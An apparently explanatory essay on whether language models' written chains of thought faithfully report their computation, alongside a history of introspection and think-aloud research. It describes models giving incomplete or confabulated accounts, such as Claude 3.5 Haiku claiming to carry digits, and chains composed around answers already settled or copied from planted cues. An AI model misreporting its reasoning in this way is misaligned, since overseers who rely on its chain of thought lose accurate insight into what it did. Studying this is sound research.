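# Observing Reasoning as It Happens, and Whether a Stated Chain of Thought Reports It Faithfully

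## What is a faithful report of a reasoning process?

A report of a reasoning process is a thinker's own account of the steps they took to reach an answer. People give such reports when they explain a decision or talk through a problem aloud, and psychologists collect them as evidence about thought. Many large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce similar-looking text when they write out their working before answering. A report is *faithful* to the degree that it matches the process that produced the answer.

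A report of reasoning can be wrong even when the answer is right. Suppose a woman adds 36 and 59, says 95, and a friend asks how she got it. She replies that six and nine make fifteen, so she put down the five, carried the one, and added three, five and one to get nine tens. She could give this same reply whether it was true, incomplete or false. It would be incomplete if she also noticed that 59 is almost 60 and used that to check her answer. It would be false if she had simply taken one away from 96 and then, when her friend asked, recited the method she learned at school because that is how people explain sums. The false reply would be *confabulation*, a sincere but false account from someone unaware of making it up.

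Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, can also do this sum, and Lindsey and colleagues looked inside it to see how. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, part of the work ran through something like a lookup table, with a component for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", and part through components that calculated. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one. Barez and colleagues class this account as incomplete because it leaves out the lookup table. A harsher reader might call it invented. Either way, the researchers could check the model's account against what they found inside it, while the woman's friend has no such record of her reasoning.

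The friend wants to know what happened between the question and the answer, but she has only the products of that process, which are the 95, the fifteen that came up on the way, and any marks on paper. A person can be sure of a product without knowing the process behind it. Most adults know that six and nine make fifteen but could not say how they get it. The friend can learn little about the process from the products, since very different routes end at 95. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to tests that score language models on final answers alone. Its example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose loss of speech left his reasoning intact but took away other people's direct access to it. A report restores some of that access, but it is also a product, so someone still has to ask what process produced it.

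A *concurrent report* describes a process while it is running, as when someone adds a column of figures aloud. A *retrospective report* describes a process after it has ended, from memory or reconstruction. Talking takes attention, so a concurrent report may alter the thinking it describes. A retrospective report cannot do this, but memory is incomplete, and people fill the gaps with what they assume must have happened.

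The woman's account of her sum is retrospective, and so is the model's, since the researchers asked for it after the model had answered. Barez and colleagues list the model's account among the failures of *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. That classification is a little loose, because a chain of thought is a concurrent report, and a model that misdescribes a finished sum might still write accurate working for the next one.

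### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. It splits the text into *tokens*, each a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer updates every list by mixing in information from the lists for earlier tokens and then transforming the result. The numbers the model computes along the way are its *activations*. They change with every input, unlike the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine what each layer does.

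One run through all the layers is a *forward pass*. It gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score for how likely that token is to come next, and the program picks one, usually with some randomness. The program adds that token to the text, and the next forward pass starts from the longer text. A model writes "95" and a ten-page proof in the same way, one token per pass, until it produces a token that marks the end.

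The number of layers does not grow with the difficulty of the question. Nwadike and colleagues explain that a single pass can apply a fixed sequence of operations but struggles with an open-ended search, in which each result decides the next step and the search stops only when it finds its target. Writing down intermediate results gets around this limit, because the next pass can start from them and the model can take as many passes as the problem needs. Merrill and Sabharwal, cited by Nwadike and colleagues, show mathematically that under idealised conditions, a *transformer* (the standard model design) that may write a given number of intermediate tokens can simulate any computation of that many steps on a Turing machine, the textbook abstraction of a computer.

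Barez and colleagues use the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model writes that the square of the third side is 25 + 144 = 169, so that side is 13 cm, and the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. When it writes the last line, the 13 is part of its input, just as the 5 and the 12 from the question are. So a chain of thought is working material as well as a record, like a carried digit in a sum on paper. But the forward pass that produces the 30 may or may not use the 13.

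The written words do not carry all the information that passes from one step to the next. At each new position, a layer can also draw on activations from earlier positions, so something the model computed while writing one word can influence a later word without appearing in the text. The model also runs many computations in parallel within each pass, but it writes the text sequentially. A chain of thought can be unfaithful because the text does not include all of this computation.

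A model may write a chain of thought because a user asks for one ("think step by step") or shows it examples of worked solutions. The models that developers now sell as *reasoning models* do it without prompting because of how they were trained. Training of any language model begins with predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. For a reasoning model, developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, a program scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the kind of text that led to correct answers more probable. This produces long chains with false starts and double checks because they raise the score. In its simplest form, the reward depends only on the result, not on whether the written steps describe the model's computation.

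### Many visible traces are summaries

The "thinking" panel of a commercial chatbot often shows a summary instead of the chain of thought itself. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer documentation page covering models up to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns the raw chain. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but most of the recent models return an empty field unless developers request the summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which the model generates full thoughts and the API returns a summary of them. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company charges for raw reasoning tokens but does not expose them, and it offers a summary on request.

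OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose parameters anyone can download, are exceptions that give access to the raw text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services that host the models can pass that text on.

A summary of a chain of thought is easy to mistake for the chain itself. OpenAI's sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, is in the first person ("I want to keep it brief and to the point"), although a summariser produced it. Anthropic tells developers that its summaries preserve the key ideas. That may well be true, but a summary can keep the key ideas and drop the one aside that would have shown where an answer came from. The summary may misrepresent the chain, and the chain may misrepresent the model's computation. Research on faithfulness is mostly about the second problem, and ordinary users of these products cannot check for either.

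### Four requirements

Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that gives a correct *causal abstraction* of the computation behind an output. A causal abstraction is a simpler description whose parts correspond to parts of the real mechanism, so that changing a part has the effect the description predicts. For example, "It found the third side, 13, and added it to the other two" is a correct abstraction if something in the computation plays the role of the 13 and changing it changes the perimeter accordingly. The description can leave out nearly everything else, and Barez and colleagues do not ask a chain to list every internal operation, which would make it unreadable.

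They break the definition down into four requirements. The triangle can supply a failure of each.

1. *Causal relevance.* Each step has to make a difference. If one could replace a step with its negation and the answer would stay the same, the step is idle. A chain fails here if it remarks, on the way to 30 cm, that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees.
2. *Causal dependence.* The answer has to come from the written steps, so that changing them would change it. Suppose the question includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies the 32 into its last step and gives it as the answer. The careful steps above it had no part in the result.
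3. *Completeness.* The chain has to disclose every factor that was critical to the answer. It fails if the written calculation did contribute, but the model also recognised 5, 12 and 13 as a familiar set of sides and the text never mentions it.
4. *Soundness.* The steps have to meet the standards of good reasoning, such as logic and correct arithmetic. A chain fails if it takes the square root of 169 to be 16 and goes on to a perimeter of 33 cm.

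The first two are close relatives. Relevance is a demand on each step, and dependence is a demand on the answer. A chain with one line of padding can satisfy dependence, while a chain that the model composes around an answer it has already settled on satisfies neither. (The copied 32 breaks completeness too, since the text does not mention where the number came from.)

Testing relevance by negating a step can miss steps that the model used. Barez and colleagues point out that models often have several routes to the same answer, and that another can take over when something blocks the first. Changing a step the model used would then leave the answer the same, and they count that as a failure of relevance. This seems too strict. If the woman carried the one but could also have found the answer as "one less than 96", a slip in the carrying might not have changed her answer, and her report of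 carrying would still be true.

Completeness is the most disputed part of faithfulness, because somebody has to decide which factors were critical. Hint tests plant a cue to an answer and check whether a model that follows the cue mentions it. They treat leaving out the cue as evidence that the chain is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava object, in a paper that Nwadike and colleagues discuss, that these tests conflate whether the written steps helped cause the answer with whether they mention everything that did. A chain's steps could help cause the answer without mentioning every factor that did. Barez and colleagues partly agree, allowing that an incomplete chain can still be informative if its steps are relevant and the answer depends on them.

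Barez and colleagues call soundness "not a strict requirement" because a model can itself reason badly, but a few lines later they say that the four requirements, soundness among them, are jointly necessary. The paper's history partly explains this inconsistency. Their 2025 preprint defined a faithful chain as one that is procedurally correct *and* reflects the model's decision process. The 2026 definition asks that a chain identify the causally important factors and describe correctly how they relate, and it no longer requires the reasoning to be good. The newer wording is better because a chain can faithfully report a mistake. If a model answers 33 cm because it took the root of 169 to be 16, a chain that includes this step reports the calculation accurately and shows where it went wrong.

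### Plausibility, legibility and correctness

Nwadike and colleagues call a chain of thought *valid* when its steps are correct by the rules of the subject and consistent with one another, and *faithful* when it reflects the information the model relied on. A chain can have either property without the other, and both are separate from whether the final answer is correct.

*Plausibility* is how convincing an account sounds to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Models are very good at producing plausible accounts. In *Unreliable narrators* (2026), written for the Canadian research institute Amii, Alona Fyshe compares their reasoning text to what a tutor might say to a student. Barez and colleagues imagine a medical model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then explains it from textbook medicine. The explanation is plausible and medically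 sound, and the doctor can use it to check the diagnosis. But it misdescribes how the model reached that diagnosis, so she can't tell from it that the model may misdiagnose the next patient by copying from cases that only look similar.

In another of their examples, the written reasoning does direct harm. A self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign, and the written reasoning is "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believe the text will look for a failure to detect the cyclist, when the fault is in the classification.

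*Legibility* is whether a reader can follow the text. A chain in a private shorthand could track the computation closely and still be useless to a person, and polishing a chain does not make it more faithful. Commercial summaries are easier to read than the raw text but, if anything, less faithful. A summariser that works from the chain cannot restore anything the chain left out.

Even a single short answer can have some of these properties and lack others. Barez and colleagues describe a chain that gives a triangle's third side as 16 cm, then a line later uses 13 cm for that side without comment and gets the correct perimeter of 30 cm. The text is legible, and a quick reader would find it plausible, but it does not record how the model corrected the error.

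## Why does attending to a thought tend to stop or replace it?

The woman who added 36 and 59 might have given her friend a better answer if she had paid attention to her thinking as she did the sum. That would have been *introspection*, which means reporting on one's own mental states by some means other than observing one's own behaviour. But she would have had to attend to her thinking and do the addition at the same time. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the nineteenth century about whether anyone can do this, and about what happens to the thought when they try.

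### Comte's argument and Mill's reply

The French philosopher Auguste Comte said in 1830 that nobody can. The American psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), translated the passage, and in steps the argument runs:

1. A person reasons with the intellect.
2. A person also observes with the intellect.
3. An organ cannot observe its own activity while it is busy with that activity.
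4. So nobody can observe their own reasoning while it is going on.

Comte concludes that a thinker cannot divide into two people, one who reasons and one who watches. He makes a partial exception for emotions, which he believed had their own organs, though he thought that anyone feeling a strong emotion is in no state to observe it. He also mocks advocates of introspection for telling people to shut out the senses and stop all intellectual work, since even a simple calculation would interfere, and then to contemplate a mind in which nothing is happening.

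Comte gives no argument for the third step and only asks how observation could take place if the two organs are one. The second step is weaker still, because it depends on anatomy. One part of a brain may well keep track of another, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), the philosopher David Armstrong proposed in 1968 that introspection is a "self-scanning process in the brain". Comte also accepted the phrenologists' division of the intellect into organs of meditation and organs of observation, so he could have let one observe the other, unless he meant only observation of the outside world. That leaves a claim about capacity, that two separate parts of a brain can still draw on the same limited attention.

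John Stuart Mill gave two answers to Comte's objection to self-observation in *Auguste Comte and Positivism* (1865). One is that people can attend to several things at once. Dividing attention weakens it, which makes self-observation hard but not impossible. The other is that a person can study a thought through memory just after having it, while the impression is fresh. Mill believed that most of our best knowledge of our own thinking comes this way. He also asked how Comte expected to read other people's minds from their behaviour without first learning from his own case what the signs meant.

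The appeal to memory refutes the claim that people can know nothing of their own reasoning, but not Comte's conclusion about thoughts in progress. Mill adds, "Whatever we are directly aware of, we can directly observe," but this doesn't follow. In 1874 the Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano distinguished *inner perception*, the incidental awareness people have of their thinking while they attend to something else, from *inner observation*, the deliberate study of it. The woman can be aware that she is adding without being able to inspect how she does it. James similarly remarks that if having thoughts were enough to make someone a psychologist, babies in the cradle would be psychologists. A psychologist also has to name thoughts, compare them and relate them to other things.

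### James on naming a feeling and catching a thought

James sided with Mill on practice, but he agreed with Comte on the principle that a feeling must already be past before anyone can name or judge it. He applied this even to remarks like "I feel tired", which seem to report a feeling as the speaker has it. By then, he argued, the speaker's state was no longer plain tiredness but "the state of saying-I-feel-tired", and naming the tiredness had weakened it.

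The claim is easy to overstate. Saying "I feel tired" adds something to the speaker's state, but the tiredness may continue. James allows in a footnote that when a feeling exists before it is named and returns afterward, there is little practical risk in talking as if the feeling knew itself, and that prompt judgments of this kind are probably very reliable. So the argument is a problem only for states that do not outlast being named.

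Thoughts in progress are states of that sort, and James discusses them in his chapter on the stream of thought, in a passage he had already published in the journal *Mind* in 1884. He compares thinking to a bird's life, which alternates between perching and flying. The perches, which he calls *substantive parts*, are mostly images and words that a person can hold in mind and contemplate. The flights, or *transitive parts*, are the felt movements from one perch to the next, and they are filled with thoughts of relations.

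In the woman's sum, "six and nine" and "fifteen" are perches. If she stops halfway to look at the flight between them, the movement is gone, and she probably finds the word "nine" in her mind. If she waits until she gets to fifteen, the answer is so much more vivid than the movement that she can no longer make the movement out. James compares the attempt to grabbing a spinning top to find out about its motion, or turning up the gaslight fast enough to see what the dark looks like.

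James thought this had misled whole schools of philosophy. Hume and his followers could not find any feeling that corresponded to a relation, so they treated the mind as a row of separate sensations and ideas. Their opponents could not find one either, and concluded that we know relations through a pure Intellect above all feeling. James replied that people do feel relations, and that we ought to speak of a feeling of *if* or a feeling of *but* as readily as a feeling of blue.

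James believes that transitive feelings exist even though nobody can catch one. He says the demand to produce one is as unfair as Zeno's demand to say where a moving arrow is. That comparison excuses him from producing one, but it isn't evidence that they exist. For that, he argues that people know how things are related, and that nearly every conjunction and preposition marks some shade of relation. He infers that there must be feelings in which people know these relations. Someone who thinks the brain can register a relation without any accompanying feeling will not accept this, and by James's own account introspection can't settle the matter.

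Whatever happens between "six and nine" and "fifteen", and whether or not the woman feels it, she will tend to report only those two thoughts, so reports of thinking over-represent the stopping places.

### Competition, replacement and loss in words

There are at least three different things that can go wrong here, and these writers often run them together.

The simplest explanation is competition for attention. Adding takes attention, so does watching oneself add, and there may not be enough for both. Mill conceded that attention weakens when divided. Brentano held that inner observation always disturbs its object because it demands full attention. Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the first laboratory for experimental psychology, agreed that it often does, and warned that the effort to observe would drive away faint and involuntary processes altogether. If competition is the only cause, the disturbance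 should depend on how much attention the task needs. Watching should disrupt a hard sum but not an easy, well-practised one. Experiments on thinking aloud can test this prediction. Competition alone therefore cannot support Comte's claim that such observation is "impossible".

Even if the woman had unlimited attention, a thought about her own mind would replace her thought about six and nine, because a thought about adding is not a step in adding. This is James's main point about naming, and some philosophers still defend a milder version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Hill and Jesse Prinz both hold that introspection often intensifies or otherwise changes the experience it targets, and Hill adds that it can even create one. Psychologists call it *reactivity* when observing or reporting a process changes it.

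The argument from replacement has a gap, because a new thought need not end the old one. A person who thinks "I feel tired" is still tired. Reasoning is more fragile, because each step depends on keeping the previous one in mind. If the woman turns her attention from the nine to how she is handling it, she may lose the nine. She may not lose it if a practised routine is already producing the fifteen without her help. The sum then continues undisturbed, and she only fails to observe it.

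The third problem is putting a state into words, which would be difficult even for someone with a perfect memory. James points out that most of our vocabulary is for outward things, so we describe a smell by naming violets and a colour by naming an orange. He adds that we tend to overlook states that have no name, and that we assume a thought has the same parts as the thing it is about. According to Prinz, a person who attends to an experience can know it in fine detail but can express and keep only a crude classification of it.

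Verbal loss matters least when the thought was already in words, and most for the relations between thoughts, because, as James observes, no language has enough words for all their shades. If the woman silently said "carry the one", she can repeat it aloud with nothing missing. Unlike competition and replacement, verbal loss can make a report wrong without disturbing the thinking.

People can still judge some of their own mental states fairly well. A pain usually lasts longer than the sentence "my tooth hurts", so reporting it does not end it, although attending to a pain may sharpen it and "throbbing" may describe it badly. Finer judgments are less reliable. James asks who can be sure of the order in which very quick feelings occurred, or which of two brief ones lasted longer.

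Images are a harder case. James lists sensory images among the perches, which a person can contemplate indefinitely without their changing. On Hill's view, though, attention may enrich an image. Someone who pictures her kitchen and then checks whether the kettle is blue may add the blue as she looks, and she can't compare the picture with what it was before she checked. Attention can't alter a finished thought, like the fifteen, but a person may misremember it, as with any retrospective report.

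### Is the target present or just past?

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, argues against the idea of an inner "look" at one's own thoughts that cannot be mistaken. One of his arguments is that a person can comment on their own performance, and then comment on that comment, but no comment is ever about itself. If someone doing a sum says "now I'm carrying the one", the remark is about the carrying. Reporting that remark takes a second remark, which is itself unreported, so one remark is always left out.

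Ryle's point is that a running account can't be complete at the moment someone gives it. This follows from logic, not from limited attention or the fragility of thoughts, and it doesn't support Comte's argument. A radio commentator's description of a match can't include a description of itself, but the match continues while he describes it. No particular thought is permanently left out, because a later comment can always cover what an earlier one missed. The point matters when talking is part of the thinking, as when someone talks herself through a sum, because her latest remark is a step in the reasoning that no remark yet covers.

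Some present-day philosophers think that certain self-reports avoid the lag between having a thought and reporting it. Tyler Burge argued in 1988 that when a person thinks "I am thinking of a banana", the thought of the banana is part of the thought about it, so no time passes between the two and the person cannot be wrong. Replacement does no harm in this case because the new thought contains the old one.

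Contemporary definitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, describe introspection as learning about one's current, or perhaps very recent, mental states. Which of these it is depends on how introspection works. If it detects a state that already exists, the state causes the judgment, and because a cause ordinarily comes before its effect, the state is probably just past, if only by a fraction of a second. If the judgment contains the state, as in Burge's cases, the state is present. Both accounts could be right about different states. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that introspection is a changing mix of processes that people use as needed, rather than a single faculty.

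I think the detection model is the relevant one for reports of reasoning. "I am thinking that six and nine make fifteen" guarantees that the woman is thinking it, but doesn't show whether she counted, remembered a table or took one from sixteen. Her friend asked how she got the answer, and Burge's argument covers only what she is thinking.

### The laboratories and the dispute over imageless thought

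An account of reasoning that has to come from memory is only as good as that memory. In a passage that James quotes, Wundt advised psychologists to rely on memory as far as possible and to use experiences that came unexpectedly. But by 1888 he was stressing two problems with memory. It cannot reveal anything new about the process, because a person can work only with what they remember. It can also bring in foreign material, because people confuse one remembered process with another that they associate with it. Memory also cannot recover an influence that the person never noticed, which is one source of mistakes about why people chose as they did.

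Wundt's solution was to use trained observers and limit direct observation to simple processes. He thought that seeing red is much the same whether or not one is studying the experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reportedly gave no credit to observers with fewer than 50,000 practice trials, and the American psychologist Edward Titchener wrote a 1,600-page training manual. Wundt used other methods to study complex thinking, such as the study of language, mythology and culture.

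Psychologists in Würzburg, Germany, studied thinking in the laboratory anyway, by having people describe it afterwards. Titchener's *The Schema of Introspection* (1912) describes their procedures. Karl Marbe had people make a judgment and then immediately describe what they had experienced. Henry Watt set small problems, such as finding a broader concept that covers a given one, and wrote down everything the person reported afterwards. Narziss Ach took the most care to keep the describing from interfering with the thinking. He divided each trial into a fore-period, a main period and an after-period, and told his observers to describe their experience in the last. He believed that the experience left a trace that could stay clear for several minutes, and one observer said it was all there at once, as if in a nutshell.

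Georg Elias Müller, a German specialist in memory, doubted this. He objected that no report of a fairly complicated experience could be anywhere near complete, that the traces were selective and sometimes misleading, and that Ach's constant questioning was risky. He also thought it dangerous to suggest to observers that what they found in the after-period was identical to the original experience. Müller called a mental process *free* if the intention to observe did not influence it and *controlled* if it did, and he insisted that psychologists need a reason before generalising from controlled processes to free ones.

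Results from Titchener's own laboratory at Cornell gave Müller some support. Observers there never clearly recalled a whole experience, only passages, which seemed always to be ones they had "marked" for report during the experience. This counts against Ach's design, because marking a passage is already a way of observing it, so the after-period had not kept observation out of the main period. Between the marked passages, observers tended to fill in what the thought had meant instead of describing what it had been like, especially if they had little practice.

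Some of the Würzburg observers reported thoughts with no image or other sensory content, and their experimenters concluded that thought has elements of its own. Other psychologists denied that *imageless thought* existed. Neither side could show that the other was wrong. When an observer reported a thought without an image, a sceptic could say that they had missed a faint image or had given the thought's meaning instead of describing it. When an observer at a rival laboratory reported an image, a defender of imageless thought could say that training had taught them to produce it. Attending to a thought can replace it, and putting it into words can lose some of its content, so both objections were reasonable. But each side could use them to discount any unwelcome report, and neither had an independent way to tell when they applied.

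Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, describes the result as a standoff of "my introspection against yours" and says that pure introspectionism ended in the 1920s, once psychologists accepted that science depends on data other people can check. He also criticises an earlier defence against the charge that observing a thought interferes with it. This defence held that people passively register their mental contents as they arise, so an observer can attend to contents still present at the edge of consciousness. Sackur objects that anyone who relies on this defence has to accept a theory of consciousness before trusting the method used to study it, which he likens to being able to measure temperature only by accepting one particular theory of heat.

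Introspective psychologists did agree on some questions about the senses, such as the limits of what people can perceive. The mechanisms would lead us to expect roughly this, since a sensation of red stays steady while someone attends to it, unlike a step of reasoning. Sensory researchers also had an advantage unrelated to introspection, because they could change the light and see whether the reports changed with it, while nobody at Würzburg or Cornell could vary a thought in the same way.

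Russell Hurlburt and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi later gave people beepers that went off at long, unpredictable intervals during everyday life, and asked them to describe their experience in the moment before each beep. Because the wearers don't know when the beep is coming, they are less likely to be observing themselves beforehand, which Ach's observers could hardly avoid. They still have to remember the moment and put it into words. A random beep would also be very unlikely to catch the woman in the instant between "six and nine" and "fifteen".

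## Does thinking aloud change the thinking?

If the woman had thought aloud while adding 36 and 59, her friend could have heard the steps as they happened instead of relying on her memory of them. But talking might have changed how she added. Psychologists test for this by giving two groups the same problems, having one group think aloud and the other work silently, and comparing how many problems each group solves and how long they take.

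Most of these experiments respond in some way to a theory that K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University published in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). Many psychologists at the time dismissed spoken reports of thinking as leftover introspection. Ericsson and Simon objected that these psychologists routinely accepted a participant's "yes" or other spoken answer as hard data. They proposed treating whatever a person says as behaviour to explain, like an eye movement, without assuming that it describes the mind accurately. This approach requires a theory of how people produce reports, and Sackur criticised the older introspectionists for something similar. Ericsson and Simon replied that weighing something also requires a rudimentary theory of the balance, and that researchers can test a theory of the instrument along with the theory of what it measures.

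### What people can voice without changing course

In their model, short-term memory holds whatever a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at a time, and the person can voice those items directly. Some of them also pass into long-term memory, which takes eight to ten seconds of processing for each new item, and the person may be able to retrieve them later. The person cannot report steps that never enter short-term memory.

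Ericsson and Simon list what might pass through short-term memory when someone multiplies 17 by 45. The list includes the two numbers, the 7, a carried 3, the first product of 315, and finally 765. It doesn't include how the person knew that seven fives are 35, because an adult retrieves that from long-term memory and only the result enters short-term memory. With practice, more steps become automatic. James thought that people feel the transitions between thoughts but cannot catch them. Ericsson and Simon's account doesn't depend on that feeling, but they too expect reports to consist mostly of results rather than the steps between them.

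Ericsson and Simon's central claim is that speaking disturbs thinking only when the instruction calls for information that the person would not otherwise have attended to. They distinguish three levels of verbalisation on this basis. *Level 1* is voicing thoughts that are already in words. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) gives examples from people multiplying 24 by 36 in their heads, such as "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". Six fours are 24, so the person carries the 2 and adds it to twelve to get fourteen, which makes 144. Thirty times 24 is then 720. People talking like this use fragments and rarely correct themselves, because they are not addressing anyone. Ericsson and Simon predict that Level 1 speech changes neither the method nor the speed of thinking.

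Suppose instead that the person pictures the two products one above the other, as on paper, and says "seven twenty goes underneath". This is *Level 2*, because the person has to find words for a thought they already have. Finding the words takes time, and the person may skip it when the sum gets hard. But it brings no new information to mind, so Ericsson and Simon expect the person to calculate more slowly, using the same steps.

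At *Level 3* the experimenter asks the person to do something extra, such as explain why they started with the six or mention only the carries. The person then has to come up with a reason or check each thought against the request, and these new thoughts can change how the calculation proceeds. Ericsson and Simon suggest that people who must explain themselves tend to adopt orderly strategies, which are easier to describe.

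### Evidence for the model

Ericsson and Simon's 1980 review includes an experiment by Karpf, who had 40 people think aloud and 20 work silently while they learned which of two letters was the right one. The letters differed in size, colour, border and other visible features, so the talkers had to put what they saw into words. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but the talkers took about 50% longer, as expected at Level 2.

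Asking for reasons has a different effect. Gagné and Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one at a time. People who had to state a reason for every move needed fewer moves and later did better on a harder version with six discs. Wilder and Harvey repeated the experiment with a group who gave their reasons silently, and that group improved just as much. So looking for reasons changed the thinking, and saying them aloud added nothing.

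*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who reported their thoughts while working with people who did the same task silently. The average effect of plain thinking aloud on performance was r = –.03, on a correlation scale from –1 to 1, and could not be distinguished from zero. If half of all the problems were solved, that would mean a success rate of about 48.5% for people thinking aloud and 51.5% for the silent group. The effect stayed near zero after allowing for whether the task was mainly visual. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than silent people. All kinds of reporting tended to make tasks take longer.

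Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, break these figures down. Of the studies, 47 (1,995 participants) used plain thinking aloud and 27 (875 participants) asked for explanations. They also describe an experiment by Dickson and colleagues in which people fought a simulated forest fire, and those who gave reasons for their actions did worse than those who kept quiet. A Tower of Hanoi player who stops to find a reason is planning the next move, but the simulated fire kept spreading while people explained.

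The meta-analysis is good evidence for the model, though Ericsson helped produce both. Its main weakness is that the average effect would also be near zero if talking helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

### Tasks on which talking made a difference

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, found such a mixture. They had 24 students do four tasks, thinking aloud on one and working silently on another. The tasks were solving five-letter anagrams, choosing the better of two gambles, adding three three-digit numbers in their heads, and completing visual patterns (Raven's matrices).

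| Task | Change in accuracy when thinking aloud | Typical time, silent and aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | No reliable change | 14.2 s and 20.4 s |
| Gambles | Up 20 percentage points | 33.8 s and 41.2 s |
| Mental addition | Down 14 percentage points | 14.8 s and 15.9 s |
| Raven's matrices | No reliable change | 35.8 s and 38.4 s |

The differences in time were reliable only for the anagrams and the gambles.

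Performance on the addition task fell, as one would expect if talking and thinking compete for attention. Russo and colleagues made people add the columns from right to left without going back, so they had to remember partial results while they spoke. Ericsson and Simon had warned by 1984 that talking could disrupt tasks that load short-term memory heavily. The gambles are harder for their model to explain, because the material was already verbal and the model predicts no change. One pair offered a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30. The reliable way to choose is to multiply each chance by its payoff, which is tedious. Russo and colleagues guess that people took fewer shortcuts when they knew someone would hear their working. Raven's matrices seemed more likely to be disrupted, because people had to put pictures into words, but thinking aloud had no reliable effect on them.

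Each accuracy figure rests on 270 trials by only six people, so one or two unusual students could have strongly influenced it. Even so, the advice that Russo and colleagues draw from the results seems sound. They recommend always including a silent group instead of relying on the theory to predict which tasks thinking aloud won't affect.

Other evidence of harm comes from work on *verbal overshadowing*, the name Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler gave in 1990 to cases where describing something makes people worse at recognising it. People who described a face they had seen were later less able to pick it out than people who had not described it. Lane and Schooler (2004), in *Skimming the Surface*, attribute this to attention. Separate features, such as a nose, are easier to describe than the relations between them, so describing a face draws attention away from those relations,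 which people need to recognise it.

In 2014 Alogna and colleagues published the results of repeating the 1990 experiment in many laboratories, under a plan fixed in advance. Describing the face immediately after seeing it lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points, and describing it twenty minutes later lowered them by 16, compared with 25 in the original experiment. The effect is real, but it was much smaller than first reported when people described the face immediately. It doesn't contradict Ericsson and Simon, because describing a remembered face feature by feature for several minutes is very different from voicing whatever comes to mind.

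*Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) made a more direct challenge by testing *insight problems*, which people tend to solve suddenly after getting stuck. In one well-known riddle, a father dies in a car accident, and the doctor who receives his injured son at the hospital recognises the boy as their own child. The answer is that the doctor is the boy's mother. Schooler and colleagues suggest that the missing idea grows stronger outside awareness until it becomes conscious, and that talking keeps people's attention on ideas they can already put into words.

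*Thoughts beyond words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) reports four experiments. In the first, the researchers interrupted people partway through a problem and asked some to describe their strategies and others to do something unrelated. Those who described their strategies solved fewer problems. The second experiment ruled out the explanation that the interruption had helped the others. In the third, people thought aloud without being asked to explain their thinking, which impaired their performance on insight problems but had no effect on ordinary ones. The harm remained in the fourth, when the researchers encouraged people to consider alternative approaches. Schooler and Melcher (1995), in *The ineffability of insight*, again found harm only on insight problems.

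Schooler and colleagues also reinterpret an earlier result that Ericsson and Simon had taken as support for their own view. Weisberg and Suls had reported that 24% of people solved insight problems when thinking aloud, compared with 44% when working silently. These figures came from separate experiments that differed in other ways too, and Schooler and colleagues accept that they are only a hint.

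Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty raised several objections to the 1993 results in *Verbalization and problem solving* (2010). The main experiments used only three insight problems and four ordinary ones, and at least two of the insight problems were largely spatial, while the ordinary ones were mostly verbal. The instructions told people to voice "anything you read", which may have led them to reread the question and become more attached to their first interpretation of it. The training was also brief. Fleck and Weisberg trained people more thoroughly and found no difference between 34 who thought aloud and 18 who did not on a classic insight puzzle. Weisberg later found no difference on three insight problems with 55 people in each group.

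Gilhooly and colleagues then ran a larger test. They gave 32 problems to 40 people who thought aloud and 40 who worked silently. Half of the problems needed insight, and each half was split evenly between verbal and spatial problems. The effect of thinking aloud did not depend on whether a problem needed insight. People who thought aloud did worse than silent people on 14 of the 16 spatial problems but on only 3 of the 16 verbal ones. Most of the differences on individual problems were too small to be reliable, but the overall contrast between spatial and verbal problems was reliable.

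This counts against the special role that Schooler and colleagues gave to insight, but it also seems to conflict with Ericsson and Simon's claim that putting a picture into words should only slow people down. Slowing alone may explain it, however, because everyone had four minutes per problem and some talkers may have been on their way to an answer when time ran out. The written procedure also lists a prompt asking people to explain what they were thinking "and why", which would be a Level 3 request if the experimenters used it with this group.

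Objections to a study's instructions can be fair, but they make the model hard to refute. Ericsson and Simon suggest that researchers can use a change in performance as a clue to what people normally attend to during a task. If they can, a defender of the model can treat almost any harmful effect of talking as a sign that the instruction was at Level 3. The model can be tested only if researchers decide an instruction's level before they see the results.

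### What equal scores leave open

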